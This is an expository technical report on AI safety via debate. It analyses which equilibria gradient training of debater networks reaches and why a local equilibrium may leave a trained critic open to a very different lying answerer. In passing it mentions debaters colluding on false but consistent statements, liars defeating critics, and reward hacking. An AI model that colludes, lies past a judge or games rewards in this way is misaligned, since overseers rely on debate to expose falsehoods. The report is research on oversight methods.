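# Local equilibria in the training of AI debaters

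## Debate as a zero-sum game between trained networks

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions too hard for their human supervisors to answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue before a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a person who could not find a lie alone would recognise it once a capable opponent pointed it out. The theorems on debate describe what happens when both sides play as well as possible. Real debaters are neural networks trained through many small adjustments, so training can stop at a local equilibrium, where neither network can do better by changing itself slightly, though a large change might help it do much better.

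### The game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains exactly what the other loses, for example +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but they saw a danger in this because nobody has a prior definition of honesty to check against, and the debaters could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

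"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob counters that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched to Hawaii in the third statement, Bob should have won, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This report calls the debater that gives an answer (here Alice) the answerer and the one that attacks it (here Bob) the critic.

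The debate leaves out most of what bears on the choice (beaches, the season, the price). It follows one line of argument, which is informative only because each side picked its strongest reply at every turn. Irving and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous bound, and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue down to a single number, which the judge can test. With perfect play, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

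The result depends heavily on Bob's skill, because the rules give him a winning strategy but he has to learn it in training. For a bound of 100 binary digits, the halving takes about 100 rounds. If Alice confines her error to one half each time, a critic that chooses halves at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of following the error to the end. Once he picks a correct half, she can defend it truthfully and win.

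### Policies, weights and equilibria

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training changes; a large language model has billions of them. Given a question and the transcript so far, the weights determine the probability of each possible next statement. The network's policy is its behaviour across all possible debates. Because a training step changes the weights rather than a single argument, it may change the policy on thousands of unrelated questions at once.

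In training, each player's choice is a whole network. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call this a functional-form game in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. The game is defined by a function that takes two sets of weights and returns how well one does against the other, and this function incorporates the rules of the game and the design of the network. For debate, x is the answerer's weights, y is the critic's, and f(x, y) is the critic's average payoff over the training questions. Training pushes the critic to increase f and the answerer to decrease it. An equilibrium of this game is a pair of networks, and we can learn little from it about which argument is best on a given question.

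Four ideas from game theory and machine learning recur from here on.

A *best response* is the policy that does best against a fixed opponent. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In symbols, (x\*, y\*) is a Nash equilibrium if f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) for every other x and y, however far from x\* and y\*. *Exploitability* is how much a player loses, compared with the value of the game (the average payoff under perfect play on both sides), when the opponent plays a best response. A good record against familiar opponents is weak evidence of low exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock wins every round against an opponent who always throws scissors, but is as exploitable as the game allows because an opponent who always throws paper would win every round.

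*Gradient training* is how the networks change. The gradient of f lists how fast the payoff would change with a tiny change in each weight. The answerer steps down its gradient and the critic steps up its own:

x ← x − η · ∂f/∂x  and  y ← y + η · ∂f/∂y,

where η is a small step size. With language models, developers estimate these slopes by reinforcement learning, running many debates and strengthening whatever won. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, the rewards come from a weaker language model that stays frozen as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

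The slopes describe f only near the current weights, but a best response must be the best of all possible strategies. Checking every strategy is infeasible. In the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, the speaker estimates that the game has perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, which rules out the standard solution methods whose compute requirements depend on the size of the game.

### Why the minimax theorem does not carry over to weights

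In 1928 John von Neumann proved that a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value V if the players can randomise among their strategies (play mixed strategies). One player can guarantee an average payoff of at least V, the other can limit their average loss to V, and it makes no difference who commits first. Maurice Sion later extended the result to continuous choices. His theorem applies when each player's set of choices is bounded, closed and convex, and the payoff is convex in the minimising player's choice (a straight line or a bowl) and concave in the maximising player's (a straight line or a dome).

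Debate between policies is convex-concave because the average payoff is linear in how each player mixes its policies, and a linear function is both convex and concave. For example, suppose the answerer tosses a fair coin before each debate and follows policy A on heads and policy B on tails. Against any critic, its average payoff is the average of what A and B would have earned.

Blending weights does nothing of the kind. Averaging the weights of two networks generally yields a third network with some other behaviour. A very small game is enough to show the curvature. Let each debater choose between two lines of argument, and let the critic win if it prepares for the line the answerer takes. Write p and q for the probabilities that the answerer and the critic choose the first line, and give each debater a single weight that passes through the usual S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to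 produce its probability:

In the policies: u(p, q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)
In the weights: f(x, y) = tanh(x/2) · tanh(y/2)

With q fixed, the first expression is a straight line in p. With y fixed above zero, the second is an S-curve in x that bends upward for negative x and downward for positive x, so it is neither convex nor concave. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies games of this type, called hidden bilinear games, in which a smooth nonlinear function maps each player's weights to a strategy in a simple payoff table. A real network composes many such nonlinear functions.

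This toy game still has an equilibrium at x = y = 0, where both debaters choose at random. Without convexity, an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed, though one may still exist. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) gives a smooth payoff that has none: f(x, y) = sin(x + y). For any x the minimising player picks, the other can choose y to make the sine equal 1, and for any y the maximising player picks, the other can choose x to make it −1. Whoever moves second can always get their best possible payoff, so at every pair of values at least one player would gain by changing their choice.

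The theorem holds again if the players randomise over weights. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that any continuous payoff on closed and bounded sets has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Here a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights, which is infinite-dimensional. Jin and colleagues show that a finite collection of networks comes close enough, but the size of the collection in their bound grows in proportion to the number of weights in the opposing network. Taken at face value for a language model, the bound gives a collection of billions of networks, while developers train one or two.

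*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) gives the strongest reason for thinking that one pair of networks may suffice. A large network can contain several smaller ones and imitate a mixture of them, so the set of behaviours large networks can produce is nearly convex even though the payoff is not convex in the weights. For payoffs that are linear in each player's behaviour, as in the coin-toss argument, the paper proves that a single pair of networks can form an approximate equilibrium against smaller rivals.

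Ignoring constants and a logarithm, the guarantee for networks with p weights holds, up to a loss of ε, against rivals with about ε√p weights. With a trillion weights and a tolerance of 0.01, that covers rivals with about ten thousand weights. This is a worst-case figure, and actual protection could be far better. The proof also assumes simple fully connected networks that take one random number as input, which are very different from language models. It shows only that a pair of networks with this guarantee exists, not whether gradient steps lead to it.

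### The hopes of the 2018 paper

Irving and colleagues rest the whole proposal on one claim about the game: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They call it an empirical matter for any particular setting. If it holds, they hope for more:

- in every Nash equilibrium, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can;
- some version of gradient descent, such as self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, finds approximate Nash equilibria;
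- training is stable near those equilibria, so that honest debaters do not lose their defences and fall to a passing dishonest variant.

They speak of Nash equilibria rather than "optimal play", partly because a debater of limited capacity, such as a trained network, cannot work out everything its opponent might do, even with the full transcript in view. Debate is formally an open game, like chess, but between such debaters it behaves like a game with hidden information, like poker, where a predictable player loses and randomising matters.

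"AI safety via debate" (2018) tested honesty under strong play. The judge was a small image classifier that identified a handwritten digit from six pixels, and two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate in which the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. The debaters had no weights and chose each pixel by a tree search that ran 10,000 simulated continuations per move, so the result does not show whether gradient descent would have found such play.

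Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably to optimal play. Both debaters might learn to be honest and expose lies, then forget how to expose them once there were none left, allowing one debater to return to lying and win for a while. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement, did not guarantee that debate would arrive at optimal play or correct statements. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play in general assumes that a network which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones, which is false in games with a rock-paper-scissors structure.

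Cycling shows up in the win rates, but a local equilibrium, in which a debater wins or holds even against every opponent near it, does not. Later theory of debate mostly assumes that training reaches the right equilibrium. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that honest debaters can win with a reasonable amount of computation, but relies on self-play to produce them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists four claims that a developer would have to defend, the first of which is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that most earlier work analysed the game and ignored the learning, even though a winning strategy can exist without any learner finding it. It constructs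 cases in which competing debaters cannot learn the right answers at all, while cooperating ones learn them after a constant number of mistakes.

Gradient training may bring two debaters to a pair of networks that neither can improve by a small change. That pair may not be an equilibrium of the whole debate game. If it is not, a very different, lying opponent might be able to beat the honest debater that training produced.

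## Four kinds of equilibrium, global and local

Two debaters are in equilibrium if neither can gain by changing its weights. An equilibrium is Nash if the critic is held fixed when the answerer's weights change, and minimax if the critic can adapt to the change. Either kind can be global, meaning that no change of weights helps, or local, meaning that no small change does. This gives four kinds of equilibrium. Gradient training stops at a stationary point, where the slope of each debater's objective with respect to its own weights is zero, but this does not by itself guarantee any of the four.

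As before, the answerer (weights x) gains when f(x, y) falls, and the critic (weights y) gains when it rises.

### Global Nash and global minimax points

Recall that a pair (x\*, y\*) is a global Nash equilibrium if

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*)  for all x and y.

Each player's alternatives face the opponent's current weights.

In a global minimax point, also called a Stackelberg equilibrium, the players choose in order. The answerer commits to its weights, and the critic sees them and replies with a best response. What matters to the answerer is then φ(x) = max f(x, y′) over all y′, the payoff it concedes once the critic has replied. The pair is a global minimax point if

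f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max over y′ of f(x, y′)  for all x and y.

Jin and colleagues point out that a global minimax point exists for every continuous payoff on closed and bounded sets, while a Nash equilibrium may not exist. Their game f = sin(x + y) has no Nash equilibrium, and an answerer that commits first does equally well with any x.

Moving second is never a disadvantage. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2022) explains that the payoff when the critic leads is at most the payoff when the answerer leads, and that a pair is a global Nash equilibrium exactly when it solves the game in both orders. Its example is f = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy, where the answerer's weight x and the critic's weight y can take any value. If the answerer leads, it must choose x = 0, which gives a payoff of 0, because at any other x the critic can raise xy without limit.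 If the critic leads, its best choice is y = 0, the answerer replies with x = 1 or x = −1, and the payoff is −1/4. Each order has a solution, but no pair solves the game in both orders, so the game has no global Nash equilibrium.

At a global Nash equilibrium of debate, the right-hand inequality covers every answerer, so no liar, however different from the trained answerer x\*, can do better than x\* against the trained critic y\*. A global minimax point does not guarantee this, because the right-hand side of its inequality lets the critic choose a new y′ for each x. The trained critic only has to be the best reply to x\*, so a different answerer may easily beat it until the critic trains again.

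The fresh reply is explicit in the definition that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use for their proofs. Their α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium consists of a leader's strategy x\* and a rule r that gives the follower's reply to every leader. In the notation used here:

f(x, r(x)) ≥ f(x, y) − α  for all x and y,
f(x\*, r(x\*)) ≤ f(x, r(x)) + α  for all x.

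A trained critic is a single y. To use it as the rule r, a developer would have to retrain it for each new answerer or show that the critic replies well to every answerer with the same weights.

### Stationary points

A pair is stationary if both gradients vanish: ∂f/∂x = 0 and ∂f/∂y = 0. Where the weights have limits, a player may sit at a limit with a slope that points outside, so the definition needs an adjustment. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, use the following condition, with a tolerance ε:

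⟨x − x\*, ∂f/∂x⟩ ≥ −ε  and  ⟨y − y\*, ∂f/∂y⟩ ≤ ε  for all permitted x and y,

where the gradients are those at (x\*, y\*) and the angle brackets multiply a change of weights by the slope along it. In words, neither player gains more than ε, to a first approximation, by heading towards any permitted weights. They call such a pair a first-order Nash equilibrium, and one always exists when the payoff is smooth and the permitted sets are closed, bounded and convex.

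A stationary point need not be an equilibrium, even a local one. Suppose the critic chooses y to maximize f = y² − x² and the answerer chooses x to minimize it. The origin is stationary, but each player's choice there is the worst possible given the other's, and either player would gain by moving in any direction. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (2026) proves that gradient methods can find stationary points in some classes of nonconvex-nonconcave games, but its conditions do not require the stationary points of the follower, here the critic, to be even local maxima. Two debaters may therefore be at a stationary point where any small change to the critic would improve it.

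### Local Nash points

A local Nash point keeps the Nash inequalities but applies them only nearby. There must be some distance δ > 0 such that

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*)

for every x within δ of x\* and every y within δ of y\*. For smooth payoffs and weights without limits, every local Nash point is stationary, and the curvature of f settles most of the remaining cases.

Write f_xx for the matrix of second derivatives in the answerer's weights and f_yy for the same matrix in the critic's. A matrix of this kind is positive definite if the payoff curves upward in every direction, and negative definite if it curves downward in every direction. A stationary point is a local Nash point if

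f_xx is positive definite and f_yy is negative definite.

The answerer is then at a local minimum of the payoff and the critic at a local maximum. If the payoff curves down in some direction for the answerer, or up in some direction for the critic, the point is not a local Nash point. Otherwise, if the payoff has no curvature in some direction for either player, the test is inconclusive.

In debate, this guarantees only that no small change to the answerer, such as making a slightly bolder claim, would make it do better against the current critic, and that no small change to the critic would help it catch the current answerer more often.

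### Local minimax points

In a local minimax point, the answerer's small changes face a critic that can make a small change in reply. Jin and colleagues introduced the notion because most uses of minimax training in machine learning have a natural order. In adversarial training, for example, a developer first picks a classifier, and an attacker then looks for inputs that fool it. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point if there are a distance δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) → 0 as δ → 0, such that for every δ up to δ₀

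f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max over y′ within h(δ) of y\* of f(x, y′)

for every x within δ of x\* and every y within δ of y\*.

The function h sets how far the critic may move in reply when the answerer moves by up to δ. This distance can be much larger than δ, say 100δ or the square root of δ, because a small change in the answerer may call for a larger one in the critic. But h must shrink to zero along with δ, which keeps the definition local. If the critic needs a reply of fixed size to punish an arbitrarily small deviation, the point does not meet the definition.

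The second-order test also uses the mixed derivatives f_xy, which record how the answerer's slope shifts as the critic's weights move (f_yx is the same matrix transposed). A stationary point is a local minimax point if

f_yy is negative definite and f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx is positive definite.

The second expression is the curvature that the answerer faces after the critic's reply. With one weight each, write a, b and c for f_xx, f_yy and f_xy. Near the point, a change of s by the answerer and t by the critic alters the payoff by about

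½as² + cst + ½bt².

Since b is negative, the critic's best reply is t = −(c/b)s. Substituting this gives ½(a − c²/b)s², and the second test uses the expression in brackets. The term −c²/b is never negative, so the critic's reply never makes a deviation better for the answerer. A point that passes the local Nash test therefore also passes the local minimax test.

The difference shows in the quadratic game f = −x² + 5xy − y². At the origin both slopes are zero, f_xx = −2, f_yy = −2 and f_xy = 5. The local Nash test fails because f_xx is negative: the answerer gains by moving either way if the critic stays put. The local minimax test gives

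−2 − 5 · (−½) · 5 = 10.5,

which is positive, so the origin is a local minimax point.

In terms of debate, let x be a shift in the kind of claim the answerer relies on, negative in one direction and positive in the other, and let y be the critic's shift in response. The term −x² is what the answerer gains by surprise, 5xy is what the critic gains by following, and −y² is what the critic loses by specialising. If the answerer moves to x = 0.1 and the critic does nothing, the payoff falls from 0 to −0.01, a small win for the answerer. If the critic makes its best reply, y = 0.25, the payoff rises to 0.0525. Even a reply the same size as the answerer's move, y = 0.1, raises it to 0.03.

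The critic can deter a shift by the answerer only if it can move far enough in reply. If it can move no further than some small distance ε, the answerer profits from any shift larger than about 4.8ε, because −x² + 5xε − ε² is negative there. Zhang and colleagues show that this dependence on ε separates the two local notions. At a local minimax point, the range of deviations that the critic can deter may shrink as its permitted reply shrinks. If one fixed range works however small the permitted reply, and the payoff is continuous, the point is a local Nash point.

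The sine game gains equilibria under this definition. Where x + y = π/2, the payoff is at its maximum of 1. The answerer can lower it by moving, so no such pair is a local Nash point. But the critic can then restore it by moving the same distance the other way, which makes every such pair a local minimax point.

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems*, refine the notion further to calm local minimax points and give first- and second-order conditions for them. These conditions also cover payoffs with kinks and games in which the follower's permitted choices depend on the leader's choice.

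### When the best commitment is not a resting point

In ordinary minimisation, a global minimum is also a local minimum, but a global minimax point need not be a local minimax point. Jin and colleagues show this with f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, where x lies between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π.

For any x, the critic's payoff has peaks near y = π and y = −π, with a deep valley between them near y = 0. The peak near π represents an attack on the answerer's sources, and the peak near −π represents an attack on its reasoning. Positive x means that the answerer relies on weak sources, and negative x means that it relies on weak reasoning. An attack on sources gives the critic roughly 1 + 0.63x, and an attack on reasoning gives it roughly 1 − 0.63x. The critic can choose the larger payoff, so the answerer's best commitment is x = 0, which gives the critic 1. The global minimax points are therefore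 (0, π) and (0, −π).

Neither point is stationary. At (0, π) the answerer's slope is 0.2π, about 0.63, so it gains by moving x below zero. At x = −0.1, a critic that stays near π gets 0.94, while one that jumps to the other peak, near −π, gets 1.06. The answerer's move is a mistake only if the critic jumps. The jump is about 2π long however small the answerer's deviation, so no shrinking radius h(δ) covers it, and (0, π) is not a local minimax point.

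The other kinds of equilibrium occur at different points in the same game. The only stationary point away from the limits is the origin, where the critic is at the bottom of its valley with a payoff of −1. A local Nash point lies at the limit x = −1, with y ≈ 2.94, where the answerer relies entirely on weak reasoning while the critic keeps attacking sources. The critic's payoff there is 0.39, which looks excellent for the answerer, and no small change helps the critic. But a critic on the other peak would get 1.65 against the same answerer, well above the 1 that a careful answerer concedes.

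Zhang and colleagues give a case in which even a stationary global minimax point fails the local test. For f = x³y, the pair (0, 1) is stationary, and it is a global minimax point because the critic can punish any x other than 0 without limit. But the answerer gains by moving x slightly below 0, since x³ is then negative and y is still close to 1. The critic can punish this only by moving y from 1 to below 0, which is too large a move to count as a small reply.

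Some games have no local minimax point. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the critic's payoff is f = y² − 2xy, where the answerer sets x and the critic sets y, both between −1 and 1. The payoff curves upward in y, so its local maxima in y can only be at the two ends. When the critic is at y = 1, the answerer gains by raising x all the way to 1. There y = 1 stops being a local maximum, and the critic does better by moving to y = −1. The answerer then gains by lowering x to −1, where y = −1 stops being a local maximum too. The answerer still has a best commitment, x = 0, which limits the critic's payoff to 1.

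All this depends on keeping the definition truly local. Yuri Evtushenko's older definition, from 1974, accepts any pair that is a global minimax point within some surrounding region. Jin and colleagues show that whether a pair qualifies can depend on the region. In the cosine game, (0, −π) qualifies if the region contains both of the critic's peaks, but fails if y can only range from −2π to 0. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) also uses a chosen region when it defines equilibria over network weights for a family of protocols that includes debate. Its local Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the followers settle on whichever of their own local equilibria is worst for the leader. A claim of local equilibrium in this sense should therefore include the size of the region, because a wide region can contain attacks that small training steps would never reach.

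### How the notions fit together

For smooth payoffs, and away from any limits on the weights, the implications run in one direction:

global Nash → local Nash → local minimax → stationary.

A global Nash equilibrium is also a global minimax point, but a global minimax point need not satisfy any of the local notions, as the cosine game shows. A pair is a local Nash point exactly when it is a local minimax point regardless of which player leads. If f is convex in x and concave in y, the local notions and the global Nash equilibrium all coincide at such points.

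| Notion | Changes by the answerer | Changes by the critic | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Nash | Any size, against the current critic | Any size | No |
| Global minimax | Any size, after the critic's best reply | Any size | Yes, on closed bounded sets |
| Local Nash | Small, against the current critic | Small | No |
| Local minimax | Small, after a small reply | Small | No |
| Stationary | Slope only | Slope only | Yes, on closed bounded convex sets |

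Quadratic games are a poor guide here, although textbooks and papers often use them as examples. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a quadratic game without limits on the weights, a point is local minimax exactly when it is both stationary and global minimax. This is why the origin of −x² + 5xy − y² is a global solution. Every smooth game looks quadratic near a stationary point, so the second-order tests apply to debaters. But the quadratic approximation doesn't show whether there is a second peak further away.

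### Who commits first

A player leads if it chooses its weights, and so its whole policy, before its opponent does. The answerer may speak first in every transcript without being the leader, because the order of speech is already part of f.

The order in which players commit to their strategies can determine whether an equilibrium is good. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game close to debate, in which one network, the persuader, tries to convince another, the checker, that the answer to a question is yes, while the checker tries to answer correctly. In a good outcome, some persuader can get every true "yes" accepted, and no persuader can get a false one accepted. The paper compares eight versions of the game, varying who commits first and whether the question appears before or after the players commit.

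If the persuader commits first, the equilibria are bad. The checker replies knowing how the messages relate to the truth, so any informative message helps it reject false claims, and the persuader does best by committing to uninformative messages. If the checker commits first and sees the questions only afterwards, a pair is an equilibrium exactly when it has both good properties. A checker that left a loophole would do worse, because the persuader would exploit it. If they commit at the same time, good outcomes are Nash equilibria, but so are some useless ones, such as one where the checker ignores every message.

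*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) extends the favourable result to a game with a separate translator, which rewrites a finished solution so that the checker can follow it. In every checker-led Stackelberg equilibrium, the translation is also faithful to the solution. But Hammond and Adam-Day argue that the favourable result depends on restricting the strategies the two networks may use. They construct a decision problem that has a valid protocol, but for which being a checker-led equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be valid.

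The judge in debate training is often frozen while the debaters learn, so it resembles a checker that commits to its policy first. The favourable theorem still does not apply, because it requires a checker that chose its policy well by anticipating the replies, and developers usually use an existing model as the judge.

Between the debaters, the order determines which one has to be robust. If the answerer leads, it has to withstand the best critic for its policy, while the critic can specialise in that one answerer. A critic that leads has to withstand every answerer, including liars unlike any it has met. In the quadratic game −x² + 5xy − y², the origin is an equilibrium only when the answerer leads, because an answerer that replies to the critic can choose a large x and win by as much as it likes. The prover also leads in the theorem for prover-estimator debate, because the proof builds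 the opposing strategy by playing against a prover that has already committed. Ordinary gradient training has no built-in leader, and how closely it approximates either order depends on the relative speed of the two learners.

### One network in both roles

The definitions so far assume separate weights for each debater, but developers often train a single network to play both. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one Gemini model plays both roles under different prompts. The judge votes eight times, the answerer's reward is the fraction r of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. The rewards sum to one instead of zero, which does not affect the slopes. Each role supplies roughly half of each training batch, and both halves update the same weights.

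Call these weights w. Then x = y = w in every debate. The answerer's half of the batch pushes w in the direction −∂f/∂x, and the critic's half pushes it in the direction +∂f/∂y, with both slopes taken at (w, w). The combined step, up to a constant, is

w ← w + η · (∂f/∂y − ∂f/∂x),

and training stops when ∂f/∂y = ∂f/∂x.

This condition is weaker than that for a stationary point of the debate game, where both slopes must be zero. Two separate networks with n weights each must satisfy 2n equations, while the shared network must satisfy only n. The same study also penalizes breaking a word limit or a format rule. These penalties add terms to each role's push, so they also move the point of balance.

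For example, let f = ½(x − 1)² − ½(y + 1)², so the answerer does best with its weight x at 1 and the critic with its weight y at −1. If the two are separate networks, the only Nash equilibrium is (1, −1), with payoff 0. If they share a single weight w, the critic's half of the update is −(w + 1) and the answerer's half is −(w − 1). These add up to −2w, so w settles at 0, where neither role is at its best. Against the shared network, a separate answerer with weight 1 would win by ½, and so would a separate critic with weight −1.

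Where the shared weight settles also depends on how the batch is split. If a fraction λ of the batch trains the critic, the weight settles at 1 − 2λ, which is −½ when λ = ¾. A stationary pair of separate networks does not depend on the split, because each slope is already zero. In the quadratic game −x² + 5xy − y², both slopes equal 3w at (w, w), so with an even split the two updates cancel and the shared network never moves, whatever its weight.

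The gap closes if the game is symmetric. Anagnostides and colleagues call a game symmetric if f(x, y) = −f(y, x), meaning that swapping the two players' weights swaps their results. Differentiating both sides with respect to x and then setting x = y = w gives

∂f/∂x = −∂f/∂y  at (w, w).

Training stops only where the two slopes are equal. If both sides propose an answer and a coin toss decides who speaks first, the slopes are also negatives of each other, so both are zero where training stops. A debate between an answerer and a critic lacks this symmetry because the two jobs differ.

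Training one network in both roles can still be read as a symmetric game, though a different one. Let two networks u and v meet, and let a coin decide which of them answers. The average payoff to v is

F(u, v) = ½ [f(u, v) − f(v, u)],

which is symmetric in the sense above. Its slope in v at u = v = w is ½(∂f/∂y − ∂f/∂x), the same combination that drives the shared network. So the shared network stops at a stationary point of the coin-toss game. To a first approximation, no small change improves its total over both roles, although it could still answer better at the expense of its criticism, or the reverse.

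The same trade-off affects the second-order test. In the coin-toss game, the curvature in v at u = v = w is ½(f_yy − f_xx), and the curvature in u is its negative. Passing the local minimax test therefore means passing the local Nash test, and it no longer matters who leads. But f_yy − f_xx can be negative while f_yy is positive. With f = (3/2)x² + ½y², the shared weight settles at 0 and passes the test, although 0 is the worst setting for the critic. A separate critic would do better at any other setting, but the shared network stays at 0 because any change that improves its criticism hurts it more as an answerer.

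This problem is less serious the more the network can separate its roles. If the answerer and the critic used different weights, the two pushes could not cancel, and training would stop only at a stationary point of the original game. A language model with two prompts falls between full separation and none, because it can behave differently in each role but uses largely the same weights for both.

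## Where gradient training settles, and how hard a local equilibrium is to find

Training can circle an equilibrium forever, or settle at a pair of networks that is no equilibrium. Which of these happens depends partly on how fast the two debaters learn. Write the training step from the first section with a separate speed for the critic:

x ← x − η · ∂f/∂x  and  y ← y + τη · ∂f/∂y.

The timescale ratio τ is how much faster the critic learns than the answerer. At τ = 1 they learn equally fast. A developer can raise τ by giving the critic a larger step size or by updating it several times for each update of the answerer. Jin and colleagues note that the two methods are nearly equivalent when the steps are small.

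### Circling

The simplest game on which this procedure fails is f = xy, with one weight for each debater. Its only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Near that point it matches, up to a constant factor, the first section's toy debate, where the critic wins if it prepares for the line of argument the answerer takes. The payoff in that debate is roughly xy/4 when both weights are near zero.

Suppose the answerer leans towards the first line, so x is positive, while y is zero. The critic gains by preparing for that line, so y rises. The answerer then does better on the second line, so x falls below zero. The critic follows, the answerer switches back, and the pair has gone once around the equilibrium without getting any closer to it.

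With τ = 1, one training step turns (x, y) into (x − ηy, y + ηx). Squaring and adding the new coordinates gives

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step. With η = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further out than it began. Smaller steps slow the drift but never reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the pair moves in a circle. In the toy debate, infinitely small steps keep cosh x + cosh y constant, so the two networks also follow a closed curve back to where they started.

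If the critic updates after the answerer and responds to the answerer's new weight, the drift disappears and the pair stays on a closed loop, but it still does not converge. In the extra-gradient method, each player takes a trial step, measures its slope at the trial point, and then applies that slope from its original position. On f = xy, this multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴ at each step, which is below 1 for any η under 1, so the pair spirals inward. Zhang and colleagues prove that extra-gradient training that starts near a local Nash point converges to it if the point passes the strict second-order test. For local minimax points, they find that the method needs two different step sizes, one of which cannot be arbitrarily small.

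### How fast the critic has to learn

The quadratic game f = −x² + 5xy − y² illustrates the effect of τ. As the last section showed, its origin is a local minimax point but not a local Nash point. Whether gradient training settles there depends on how fast the critic learns relative to its opponent.

For very small steps, the weights move at the rates

dx/dt = 2x − 5y  and  dy/dt = τ(5x − 2y).

The coefficients form a 2 × 2 matrix, the Jacobian, with rows (2, −5) and (5τ, −2τ). Its trace, the sum of the diagonal, is 2 − 2τ. Its determinant is 2 · (−2τ) − (−5) · 5τ = 21τ. The weights return to the origin after any small disturbance if the trace is negative and the determinant is positive. The determinant is always positive here, so training converges to the origin from nearby weights exactly when τ > 1, that is, when the critic learns faster than the answerer.

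At τ = 1 the pair circles in the limit of small steps and spirals outward with any real step size. Above 1, the step must also be small enough, and the largest workable step for the answerer depends on τ:

| Ratio τ | Movement near the origin | Answerer's step η must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Spirals outward | No step works |
| 1 | Circles, drifting outward | No step works |
| 1.1 | Spirals inward slowly | 0.009 |
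| 2 | Spirals inward | 0.048 |
| 10 | Spirals inward | 0.086 |
| 100 | Moves inward without circling | 0.011 |

If the critic learns only slightly faster than the answerer, the pull toward the equilibrium is weak, so the steps must be very small to keep each step's outward drift below that pull. If the critic learns 100 times faster, it overshoots its own best reply unless the base step is small.

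The same calculation works for any game in which each player has one weight. If a, b and c are f_xx, f_yy and f_xy at a stationary point, the trace is τb − a and the determinant is τ(c² − ab). When the critic's curvature b is negative, the critic is at a local maximum, and the determinant is positive exactly when a − c²/b is positive, which is the second half of the local minimax test. The trace is then negative when τ > a/b. When b is positive, a large enough τ makes the trace positive, so the point repels training. So if b ≠ 0 and the critic is fast enough, the points that attract training are exactly the local minimax points.

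Jin and colleagues prove this for any number of weights. As τ goes to infinity, the attracting points of gradient descent-ascent are the strict local minimax points and possibly some degenerate points, where f_yy has zero curvature in some direction.

The result supports the idea that a fast critic keeps an answerer honest, at least against small changes, but it has three limits that matter for debate.

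No single ratio is large enough for all games. The ratio must satisfy τ > a/b, and if the critic loses little by specialising, b is close to zero and the required ratio is huge. A developer cannot work out the ratio from the design of the network, because a and b are properties of a particular equilibrium, which the developer does not know in advance.

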